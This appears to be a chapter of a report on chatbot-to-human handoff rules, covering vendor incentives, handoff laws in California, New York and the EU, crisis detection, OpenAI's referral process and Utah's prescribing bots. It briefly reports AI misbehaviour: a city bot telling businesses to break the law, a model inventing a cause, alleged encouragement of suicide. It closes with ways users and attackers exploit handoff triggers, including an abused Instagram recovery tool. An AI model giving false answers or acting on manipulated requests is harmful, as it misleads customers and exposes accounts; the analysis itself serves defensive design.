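f × (p + (1 − p) × g)

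If the bot has a 30 percent chance of a right answer and half of the customers with wrong answers leave quietly, Intercom's $0.99 fee earns it an expected $0.99 × 0.65, or about 64 cents, for keeping the conversation. A handoff under Fin's default settings earns nothing, so the fee alone would favour keeping the conversation however unlikely the bot was to be right. For the business using the bot, though, keeping this conversation has an expected cost of 0.70 × 24 = 16.8, while a worker would cost 6.

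Other pressures counter this incentive. A business can cancel its contract if its customers are unhappy. Intercom also cancels the charge when a customer returns and charges a fee for scripted handoffs, which narrows the gap between what it earns when the bot answers and when it hands over. The formula describes an incentive and is not evidence that any vendor has set its thresholds to increase its revenue. A business can protect itself by setting its own threshold, or by paying the same fee whether the bot answers or hands over.

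Understaffing can make an overly high containment forecast appear correct. Suppose the company in the table still has 300 customers per 1,000 who need staff and can easily ask for them, but a manager expects containment of 80 percent and hires only enough people for 200. The queue grows, and 100 customers hang up before anyone replies. Because they never reached a person, they count as contained, and the measured rate is 80 percent. To catch this, the company has to count customers who asked for a person separately from those who reached one.

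### Companies that brought people back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying that its assessment had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the roles were not redundant.

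The bank reported a drop of 2,000 calls a week, which across 45 jobs is about nine calls per worker per working day. That seems low for a call centre unless the calls were long, and it should have raised doubts. The bank did not publish how many customers failed to reach a person. The case is good evidence that the bank forecast its staffing needs badly, but weaker evidence about the bot, which stayed in service.

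In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its new bot had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the bot as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always choose to speak to a person.

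Klarna still used its bot for most chats and later said that it was doing the work of more than 800 agents. The main change was the assurance that a person would be available. Whatever later worried Siemiatkowski did not show up in the good early figures, which is a reason for caution about these measures. Klarna has not published the evidence behind his change of mind, so outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was missed handoffs, poor answers or the company's reputation.

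New York City is shutting down its own chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it unusable and wanted to save the money spent on it. The outlet had earlier found that the bot told businesses to break the law. This reversal was about wrong answers, which an easier route to staff would not have solved, because a business owner who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

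Companies are more likely to announce a reversal after a dispute or bad publicity, and a firm that lowers its threshold for handoffs may never mention it. These cases therefore cannot show how often automation fails.

### California's right to ask for a person

Lawmakers can regulate handoffs more easily when the trigger is a customer's request, because a request does not depend on a model's confidence score or an estimate of the customer's mood. California's governor signed AB 1609, the bill the committee analysed, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

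The final text, as published in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and protects people whose account address is in California. Its definition of services excludes free services that offer a paid upgrade, though the wording leaves some doubt about whether customers who have already upgraded are covered.

A covered business has to do the following:

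- During its regular customer-service hours, it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person in every channel it uses for service. A common command, a menu choice or a spoken request is enough.
- It must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day.
- Once the customer has reached an agent, it must make a good-faith effort to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and all waits together under an hour.

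The last duty partly addresses the problem of staff who can only pass the customer on. It limits the time lost between departments, but the law does not require anyone in the chain to have the authority to fix the customer's problem. The law's definition of an agent covers any employee, contractor or representative who provides direct customer service or support.

Pharmacies can comply by returning a phone call within one business hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business without phone support on 1 January 2027 does not have to start offering it if customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The June version of the bill set this date a year earlier, so the change gave companies until the end of 2026 to end phone support without having to restore it.

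The business must provide a way to ask for a person, but it only has to make a good-faith effort to meet the waiting times. "Commercially reasonable and practicable standards" meant to achieve compliance count as such an effort, so a 40-minute wait is not necessarily a violation. Outages, emergencies and unforeseen events beyond the company's control excuse a failure to meet any of the duties. The duties apply only during regular hours, so a traveller locked out of a rented flat at midnight may have no right to a person until morning.

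Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. If 1,000 customers wait too long, the maximum is just under $10 million if each counts separately, but only $5,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size, if a court treats the whole episode as one violation. CalChamber wanted the law to rule out penalties for each customer or call, but the final text leaves the question open.

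The exemptions cover credit-reporting agencies, telecom and water services that comply with certain state rules, and lines used only by employees or other businesses. They also cover hospitals, for billing and appointments as well as medical care. Rick Chavez Zbur, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, had named health care among the services where failing to reach a person can have serious consequences, so the hospital exemption excludes some of the cases that motivated the bill.

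The waiting limit also loosened as the bill advanced. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced a five-minute limit in January. The California Legislature describes a later version that set a 15-minute limit, required the business to estimate the wait, and let the customer choose between talking to an agent as soon as possible and making an appointment. The final law requires no estimate, and its wording lets the business make that choice. A company could apparently answer every request with an appointment for the next day and never run a live queue. Mazza and Levi's checking program would still count that as a handoff.

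An instruction that forbids a bot like Fin from handing off a conversation even when the customer asks would probably break the legal duty to provide a way to ask. Having the bot request more details first looks safer, since nothing in the law's text stops it from trying to help while the customer waits. But the time limit starts at the request, so treating the customer's silence as a withdrawal would carry some risk.

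The law also does nothing for people who never ask, such as the blender customer.

### Laws that respond to failure

California already had a narrower law that applies when automation fails. Restaurant Dive reports that a food-delivery law signed in October 2025 allows platforms to use automation for complaints but requires them to let customers promptly connect with a person if it cannot resolve the issue. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) identifies the law as AB 578. It could protect customers who don't know they can ask for a person, but someone has to recognise the failure. A platform that relied on its bot to report its own failures would miss those the bot doesn't acknowledge, like the ones found in the IBM study.

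New York City's proposal combines the two approaches. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to companies of any size doing business in the city. It would cover systems in which technology does all or substantially all of the communicating, including old phone menus. Businesses would have to tell customers that the system is automated and offer them a person. They could not repeatedly send customers to menus that do not address their problem, or give them irrelevant or incorrect answers.

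According to Brinsa, a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", would put the customer in a queue and give an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address, a contact form or a callback with a stated time for the reply. If it offers no route at all, the city would presume that it had broken the rule unless the business proved otherwise.

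This is not an absolute right to a live conversation either. The alternatives are reasonable for a shop with one employee, but a large company could use them to send customers to an inbox that nobody reads promptly. Much would depend on how the city interprets an "unreasonably" long queue.

The proposal goes further than AB 1609 in requiring records. Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's website, says businesses would have to count interactions resolved without the single-step transfer and interactions with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count measures a form of repeat contact, and a high containment rate would be less convincing if many customers kept coming back. The logs would also separate customers who reached a person from those who only joined a queue or received an alternative, which would expose the false success in the staffing example.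 They would not show whether the person fixed the problem.

Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. For 1,000 separate violations, the total would be about $3.5 million, roughly a third of California's maximum. The city planned a hearing for 19 November and has not set a start date. It called the rule the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier.

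In the European Union, Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers the right to reach a person on request when they buy financial services at a distance and the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. National laws implementing the directive have applied since 19 June 2026. Customers have this right before signing a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. The person must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract.

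This right is mainly about understanding a loan or an insurance policy before buying it. Someone disputing a card payment a year later would have to argue that the case is justified, and the directive sets no limit in minutes on the wait for a person. The EU's AI Act also requires bots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, a duty originally due to start in August 2026. Disclosure helps customers realise that they might want a person, but does not connect them to one.

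| | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | A request | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Businesses with revenue above $500 million |
| California AB 578 | Failure of the automated system | "Promptly" | Food-delivery platforms |
| New York City proposal | A request, plus a ban on unhelpful loops | No fixed limit | Any company doing business in the city |
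| EU Directive 2023/2673 | A request | No fixed limit | Sellers of financial services at a distance |

None of the four laws uses anger or low confidence as a trigger. That is sensible for now, since detectors still make many errors and a company could technically comply with such a rule by choosing a convenient threshold. But it leaves companies largely free to set their own rules for quiet, confused customers, except where a regulator can prove that the system failed them.

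### Objections from business

The trade groups behind CalChamber's letter wanted the bill to let automated systems try first and require companies to connect customers to a person only if the chatbot could not address the problem, but the legislature did not adopt this condition. The proposal had some merit, since some customers ask for a person before the bot has had a chance to help. Sam Altman of OpenAI went further, claiming in a 2025 remark quoted in the committee's analysis that AI support already makes no mistakes and needs no transfers. The best bot in Dialpad's test passed fewer than half of its scenarios, so his claim was not a safe basis for a law. Bots are improving quickly, but under the trade groups' condition the company's own system would still determine whether it had failed.

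Another objection concerns busy periods. In testimony on the original five-minute limit, the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called such limits too rigid, and CalChamber warned that companies might have to staff for peak demand at all times. The added staffing cost depends on whether companies can postpone conversations. Suppose a company has ten workers who each handle six conversations an hour, and 120 customers ask for a person during one busy hour. To keep every wait within 15 minutes, it needs at least 16 workers. If it can schedule appointments instead, its ten workers can serve 60 customers in that hour and the other 60 later. Once requests fall to 40 an hour, they can take 20 extra conversations an hour and clear the backlog in three hours.

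The final law allows this, so the objection is much weaker against it than against the five-minute version. CalChamber had asked for up to 48 hours. It was also concerned that a uniform deadline would stop companies from putting fraud or safety cases first. The appointment option helps with that concern because a routine request can wait until later in the day, but the customer may then have to wait even when the problem feels urgent to them.

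CalChamber also argued that time limits would push agents to put speed before care. The law limits how long customers wait, not how long an agent may spend with them, but a growing queue could still pressure agents to hurry. A company that responded to AB 1609 by paying agents for speed could leave them little reason to persist with difficult customers, as Taobao's pay rule did.

Internet Works, an industry group quoted in the committee's analysis, predicted that companies would replace AI with static help pages and forums. Dropping the bot would not remove the duty, because the law also covers phone support. But the law sets no 15-minute limit for email and web forms, which gives companies some reason to move customers to those slower channels. Two other objections had more success. Internet Works complained that free apps would face the same rules as paid services, and the Business Software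 Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) objected to covering services sold to businesses. The final text leaves out many free services and lines intended only for business use.

The laws will probably make automation less profitable without ending it. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer interviewed about New York's proposal in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026), expects more workforce planning and smaller savings. The laws could either increase or reduce handoffs from other triggers. Workers hired for busy hours will have spare time at quiet ones, when the bot can pass on more of its doubtful cases. During a rush, the company must try to meet the legal limit for customers who ask for a person. The easiest way to free staff for them is to raise the threshold for handoffs triggered by anger or repeated failure, which keeps customers who never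 ask with the bot for longer.

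## Handing over conversations about self-harm, violence and medical care

A right to ask for a person does little to help someone who mentions suicide to a bot but doesn't ask for a person. Companies usually cover such cases with a topic trigger, like Airbnb's fixed safety routing. Designers of these triggers favour recall over precision, because a missed handoff can end in a death, while a needless one may take only a few minutes of someone's time. False alarms still limit how low the threshold can go, because they take up time and can expose private conversations to strangers.

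### Putting a price on a missed crisis

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, lets patients send messages to their clinicians. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe a detector that picks out messages suggesting suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury and shows them to crisis specialists. Like a topic trigger, the detector selects messages that a specialist should see at once, though this is not a handoff in the strict sense because patients were writing to people rather than a bot.

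To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis. After a discussion, the group settled on 20. If p is the chance that a message is a crisis, ignoring it costs 20 × p on average and flagging it costs 1 × (1 − p). Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1/(1 + 20)

or about 4.8 percent. At that threshold, the software flags a message even if the odds are 20 to 1 that it is harmless.

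A ratio of 20 is lower than it may seem. Specialists usually dealt with a flagged message within a minute, so the group in effect treated missing a crisis as being as bad as wasting about 20 minutes of a specialist's time. That makes sense only because staff at Cerebral read the unflagged messages later, so a miss usually meant a delay. A bot would need a much higher ratio if nobody read the messages it didn't flag.

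The threshold in use was even lower, at 1 percent. The model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and 1 percent gave the lowest total cost on past messages.

### What the detector caught

The detector first looks for any of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". A simple statistical model then scores the messages that contain one. Every ten minutes, the software posts new suspected crises to a chat channel for the specialists, who mark whether each one was flagged correctly.

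| | Test on past messages | Live use, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 0.5% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 99% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 35% | 66% |

Flagging every message in the first test would have achieved a precision of 33 percent, so the detector's result gave little reason for confidence, and a company relying on that test alone might have dropped it. Precision normally falls when crisis messages become rarer, but in live use it nearly doubled. Swaminathan and colleagues explain that some of the harmless messages in the first test came from the week before a patient's crisis and were hard to tell from crisis messages. They had also retrained the model on more messages before using it live.

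In live use at Cerebral, the detector raised roughly 280 false alarms in the month, about nine a day, and missed 17 crises. If one missed crisis counts as much as 20 false alarms, these errors were together equivalent to about 620 false alarms. Leaving all of the more than 550 crises to the ordinary queue would have been equivalent to over 11,000. Favouring recall therefore placed little burden on Cerebral.

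The recall figure is probably somewhat too high. A message counted as a missed crisis only if other staff noticed it and told the specialists, so a crisis that nobody noticed counted as harmless. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the crises that the word list let through, 4 in one place and 28 in another. The higher count would put recall at about 93 percent.

The list missed phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". A current language model would probably recognise these without a list, and the team suggested that language models could also reduce false alarms. NatWest's distress check already uses a language model.

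The daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision was between 8 and 13 minutes, most of which came from the software's ten-minute cycle. Before the detector, Cerebral took more than nine hours on average to respond to a chat message. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one covers replies to chat messages in general, while the newer one ends when a specialist presses a button, which may be some time before anyone reaches the patient. Still, this mismatch is unlikely to account for such a large difference. It is unknown whether the detector prevented any harm, because the team did not track what happened to the patients.

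Specialists at Cerebral evidently had time for nine false alarms a day, but many crisis services are short of staff. Swaminathan and colleagues cite figures showing that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30 percent of chats and 56 percent of texts in 2020. In a service like that, moving a false alarm up the queue makes someone else wait longer, possibly someone in danger. Sorting the queue can still help, as it did at Crisis Text Line, another US service, which used a model to cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

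### From ChatGPT to a reviewer, a relative or the police

Cerebral's specialists could read a patient's record and act on it. OpenAI has much less information when somebody mentions suicide or violence to ChatGPT, and it doesn't describe any way for another person to join the chat. Its staff read some conversations, but the people they alert are outside the company.

| Concern | Who may be alerted | Condition |
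|---|---|---|
| Violence against others | Police | Imminent and credible risk |
| Self-harm by a teenager | Parents | Linked accounts and signs of acute distress |
| Self-harm by an adult | A trusted contact | The user has named one, and the concern is serious |

For violence, automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), these reviewers can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation with structured criteria, which only a small share of cases reach. When a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

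Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert after reviewers look at the case, but they cannot read the conversation. Adults have had a similar option since May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team then reviews the case and decides whether to send the contact a short message that gives the general reason for concern but not the chat itself. OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour but has not published how often it meets that target.

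An adult who has not named anyone gets helpline details and encouragement to call. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* quotes a 2025 statement in which OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. The new option probably helps people with the least support least, because they are the least likely to have someone to name.

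### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user in Canada, and the case went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), the same person allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life.

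O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. The detector and the first human decision both worked as intended, and a more sensitive detector would have made no difference to this account. Recall across the whole process depends on every stage. If software flags 95 percent of dangerous users and reviewers refer 40 percent of those, the police hear about 38 percent of all dangerous users.

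The word "imminent" had much to do with the outcome. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had known the date could reasonably have said it was not imminent. A rule based on imminence suits emergency calls, but it will miss people whose plans take months.

OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. But the company already knew about the account when it changed the criteria, and O'Leary does not mention any recheck of earlier bans. A company that loosens its referral criteria should recheck recent borderline cases under the new ones.

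The user got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found the account only after her name became public. O'Leary promised to improve that system, set up a direct contact with Canadian police, point users to local helplines and periodically review the thresholds of the automated detectors.

Nobody knows what the police would have done with a referral, so we cannot conclude that it would have prevented the shooting. One terrible case also does not show that the new criteria are right. O'Leary gives no figure for how many other accounts would be referred to the police under these criteria, so outsiders cannot estimate how many harmless people the police would visit.

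### The privacy objection

Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. Many people tell ChatGPT things they would tell nobody else, and some write violent fiction or vent anger they will never act on. A false alarm means that a stranger reads their conversation, and a mistaken referral could send the police to their home.

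OpenAI replies that reviewers have limited access, work within secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. It also argues that people need to read flagged conversations because software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. This is a good argument for reviewing a case before calling the police, but a weaker answer to users who object to the reading itself, because the review that protects them from a mistaken report requires another person to read their conversation.

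Trusted Contact meets the objection better than the other routes because the user chooses the contact in advance, can remove them at any time and is told beforehand that an alert may go out. This kind of consent is not available when a user threatens someone else, but the case for overriding privacy is also strongest then.

Fear of being reported can also reduce the number of crises a service finds. Suppose 1,000 users would mention suicidal thoughts, and a lower threshold raises recall from 80 to 95 percent. The service then detects 950 of them instead of 800. But if 160 of them hear about the extra alerts and keep quiet, it detects 95 percent of the remaining 840, or 798, slightly fewer than before. Measured recall is still 95 percent because it is calculated only from what people write. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure this effect, and it may be small among patients who expect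 their care team to read their messages. It could be larger among people who thought they were talking only to software.

### What the law asks of companion chatbots

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged the act and that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

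California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the bot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. They must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so a bank's bot has no such duty under it, even though the bank's customers may be in financial distress.

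Operators must refer users in crisis, but they can meet this duty by displaying a phone number. The yearly count will measure how often the trigger fired, but not how many users in crisis it missed or how many people called the number. An operator whose bot misses most crises would therefore report a low count, which could look reassuring.

### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah's pilots of prescribing bots limit the software to certain medicines and list the conditions that send a patient to a clinician. A rule that handed over every conversation on a sensitive topic would hand over all of them, because prescribing is itself a sensitive topic. A state office can suspend licensing rules for a company, usually for 12 months, while it tests its product.

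Since January 2026, Doctronic's bot has renewed existing prescriptions for medicines on a list of about 190. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the bot must pass a case to a doctor if the case falls outside its guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

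Legion's bot renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* dates the agreement it operates under to mid-March. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a request for a person as reasons for an immediate handoff. These triggers are easier to check than "clinically complex", which requires the bot to judge its own limits.

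Nolla Health's app goes further and issues first prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. Patients scan their face and answer questions about their medical history, and the app calculates a severity score. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

All three companies begin with a doctor approving everything and loosen the review in stages.

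| | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 requests per group of medicines | Next 1,000 | Random sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | Monthly 10% sample, plus every escalation or side effect |

This is a sensible way to introduce a handoff rule, because the company learns how often the software is wrong before anyone relies on it. Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement with doctors in the first stage and more than 99 percent in the second. Nolla needs 95 percent agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). Two doctors independently check each of Nolla's early prescriptions. The first two stages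 of its pilot together last at least 12 weeks, so a pilot that began in October cannot reach the third before late December.

These patient samples are small for judging rare harms. If none of n patients is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. That is 3 percent for Nolla's first 100 patients and 0.6 percent for 500. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream but would be alarming for a heart medicine. An agreement rate, like accuracy, also combines missed and needless handoffs in one figure.

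Doctronic has the longest record. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. Patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. If doctors handled the rest, the handoff triggers are set very cautiously. But some patients may have given up or wanted a medicine that was not on the list, and the figures do not separate these groups.

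In 13 of the prescription renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals were the ones the AI completed, these 13 make up at least 2 percent of them. The AI probably should have handed each of the 13 to a doctor. Doctors still approve every renewal in advance, so they can stop such mistakes before they reach the pharmacy. If doctors checked only a random sample, most of the mistakes would get through. Doctronic reports 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its data for the state.

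The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot because every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the medicine still works. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed its letter. The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was still checking each renewal. Those checks address the worry about the first stage, but the board was mainly concerned with what happens once they stop. Perrone (2026) reported in July, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program is a doctor.

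Liability may also affect how cautious the companies are, because a company that pays for its own mistakes has more reason to hand over a doubtful case. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found that Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require patients to use arbitration. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids terms that limit the company's liability for harm caused by the AI's output.

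The same researchers make the most serious criticism of the triggers themselves. Some medicines on Doctronic's list, including one for the thyroid and one for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use, and public documents do not show that the bot has access to the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. A patient whose thyroid levels have drifted out of range may feel well, answer every question truthfully and get a renewal that a doctor who had the chart would have questioned. Lowering the threshold would not help, because nothing in the conversation points to a problem. The bot would need access to the results, or a rule that sends the patient to a doctor whenever a recent test is missing.

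## How users and attackers exploit handoff rules

Utah's prescribing bots rely on what patients tell them, so a patient who wants a quick refill can avoid a handoff to a doctor by denying a side effect. Other users trigger handoffs on purpose to skip a queue, reach a worker they hope to persuade, or tie up staff. Forced handoffs mostly harm the other people waiting, while preventing a handoff can harm the company, the real owner of an account, or the user, as when a patient hides a side effect.

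### How easily users can fake each trigger

| Trigger | To force a handoff | To prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | Ask | Never ask |
| Anger | Write rudely | Stay polite |
| Low confidence | Be vague | Give clear details, true or not |
| Sensitive topic | Mention a listed topic | Leave it out |
| Repeated failure | Reject every answer | Change the request or start a new chat |

Users can set off most of these triggers with a few seconds of typing, and even repeated failure takes only minutes. The harm to others varies much more. A false request for a person takes some of a worker's time, while a false mention of suicide may take a specialist away from someone in danger.

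Some signals trigger handoffs more reliably than others, and a frustrated tone may be a weak one. In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had simulated customers bring the same 132 customer-service problems to language models in different manners. A frustrated tone changed the share of cases completed correctly by less than half a percentage point on average across 14 models. An improper handoff counted as a failure, so bots that improperly handed off frustrated customers would probably have scored worse, though the share is not itself a handoff rate.

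Persistent questions had a much larger effect. In the 41 cases where the bot should have granted the request and closed the chat, it passed 3.8 percent of neutral customers to a manager, but 31.2 percent of customers who wanted to know the reason for the outcome. In one case, the company had removed a service from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models tested restored the service, but when the customer asked why it had been removed, 17 handed the case to a manager. The other three answered from the record, which showed only that the removal was an error, and one of them made up a detail about the cause.

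These simulated customers were curious, not dishonest, and a real customer might reasonably want an explanation. But someone who wanted a manager for another reason could ask the same questions.

Customers who gave up early often lost a manager's help they were entitled to, whereas persistent customers often got help they were not entitled to. In 34 cases, the policy required the bot to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. Bots completed 48 percent of these cases when the customer said "never mind" after the refusal, compared with 72 percent when the customer was neutral. A company could fix much of this by having the bot notify the manager before it announces the refusal. In five other cases, the policy itself made the right action depend on whether the customer insisted, so a bot that responded to persistence was following the policy.

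### Does rewarding anger create more of it?

The direct evidence that people fake anger to get past bots is anecdotal, such as the old advice to raise one's voice at a phone menu. The nearest research concerns complaints on Twitter. Ma, Sun and Kekre (2015), in *The Squeaky Wheel Gets the Grease*, modelled individual customers' complaints and compliments over time and the company's responses. Many people complained mainly to get a problem fixed. The company's help improved their relationship with it but also made them more likely to complain later. *Beware of Twitter's Squeaky Wheel Trap*, from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that the net effect was still positive.

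Sun, Gao and Rui (2021), in *Does Active Service Intervention Drive More Complaints on Social Media?*, also found that helping customers led to more complaints, but they attribute the increase to customers learning that the service existed by seeing others get help. Good service reduced later complaints. They argue that traditional call centres do not have this effect because customers cannot see each other's calls. Chats with a bot are private too, although customers can still share tips, as they did with Paul English's list.

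Neither study separates sincere complaints from exaggerated ones. A customer who asks for a person straight away because the bot failed last time is not exploiting the handoff rule. To test whether an anger trigger leads customers to act angry, a company could randomly give some customers faster handoffs when they are angry, then compare the tone of their first messages in later chats with other customers'.

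Customers who reach a worker do not always get more compensation by being angrier. *When and Why a Squeakier Wheel Gets More Grease* (Glikson, Rees and colleagues, 2019) compared employees' responses to mild and intense anger in four studies. Employees who placed less value on hierarchy gave more compensation to intensely angry customers, partly because they felt threatened, while those who placed more value on it gave these customers less. When the researchers reduced the sense of threat, the first group, like the second, gave more to mildly angry customers. A company may therefore be able to make intense anger less profitable by protecting its staff, for example by letting them end abusive chats.

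Giving angry customers priority also makes polite ones wait longer. Suppose ten customers are waiting for one worker, who spends six minutes on each. In random order, they wait 27 minutes on average. If three are angry and go first, those three wait an average of 6 minutes and the other seven wait an average of 36. If the other seven then pretend to be angry too, each customer's expected wait returns to 27 minutes, and the company can no longer tell who is really upset.

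*Strategic Bidding in an Accumulating Priority Queue* (Haviv and Ravner, 2015) analyzes a queue in which customers gain priority as they wait and can pay to gain it faster. With the right pricing, customers are served according to a version of the Cμ rule, which puts those with the highest C × μ first. C is the customer's loss per minute of waiting, and μ is the rate at which the worker can serve them. A customer who loses 2 a minute and has a five-minute problem scores 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, so they should go ahead of one who loses 3 a minute and has a ten-minute problem, who scores 0.3. Payment can sort customers because those who lose most from waiting have the most reason to pay, but feigned anger can't do this because it is free.

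Selling places in the queue would favour richer customers. That would be hard to defend for a bank's fraud line and indefensible for a crisis service. Haviv and Ravner found that when others buy more priority, customers sometimes buy more themselves and sometimes buy less, so whether feigned anger would spread cannot be predicted from the theory.

### Flooding the staff

A few false requests can overwhelm a busy team. In the earlier example of a bot that resolves 60 percent of its tasks, the remaining tasks take up 80 percent of a worker's time. If fake requests take as long to handle as real ones, adding one every eight minutes raises that to 105 percent, and the queue grows without limit. An attacker could easily send that many with software that opens chats automatically.

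If the company lowers the bot's confidence threshold when the queue is long, fake handoffs also harm customers who never join the queue. With the costs used earlier, four fake conversations in the queue would lower the threshold from 75 to 50 percent. The bot would then answer alone when it had only a 60 percent chance of being right. A fraudster could also use fake handoffs to make the bot keep a doubtful refund request that it would otherwise pass to staff. Companies should therefore exclude refunds and account changes from any threshold that changes with queue length.

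### When an attacker prefers the bot

An attacker has good reason to stay with a bot that can change accounts. The clearest case is Meta's AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the recovery system failed to check whether the email address used to request a password reset belonged to the account. Strangers could therefore take over accounts without two-factor authentication, a second check at login.

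The attacks began around 17 April, and Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May. It notified 20,225 people (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). In Nebraska, Meta called its count an upper limit because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Other accounts were reportedly sold (SecurityWeek, *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*).

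Press reports say hackers tricked the chatbot, but Meta says in its letter that the tool worked as intended and blames a bug in a separate part of the system. A working ownership check would have stopped the bot from sending the link no matter how the request was worded, so training the bot to detect suspicious requests would have been a weaker fix.

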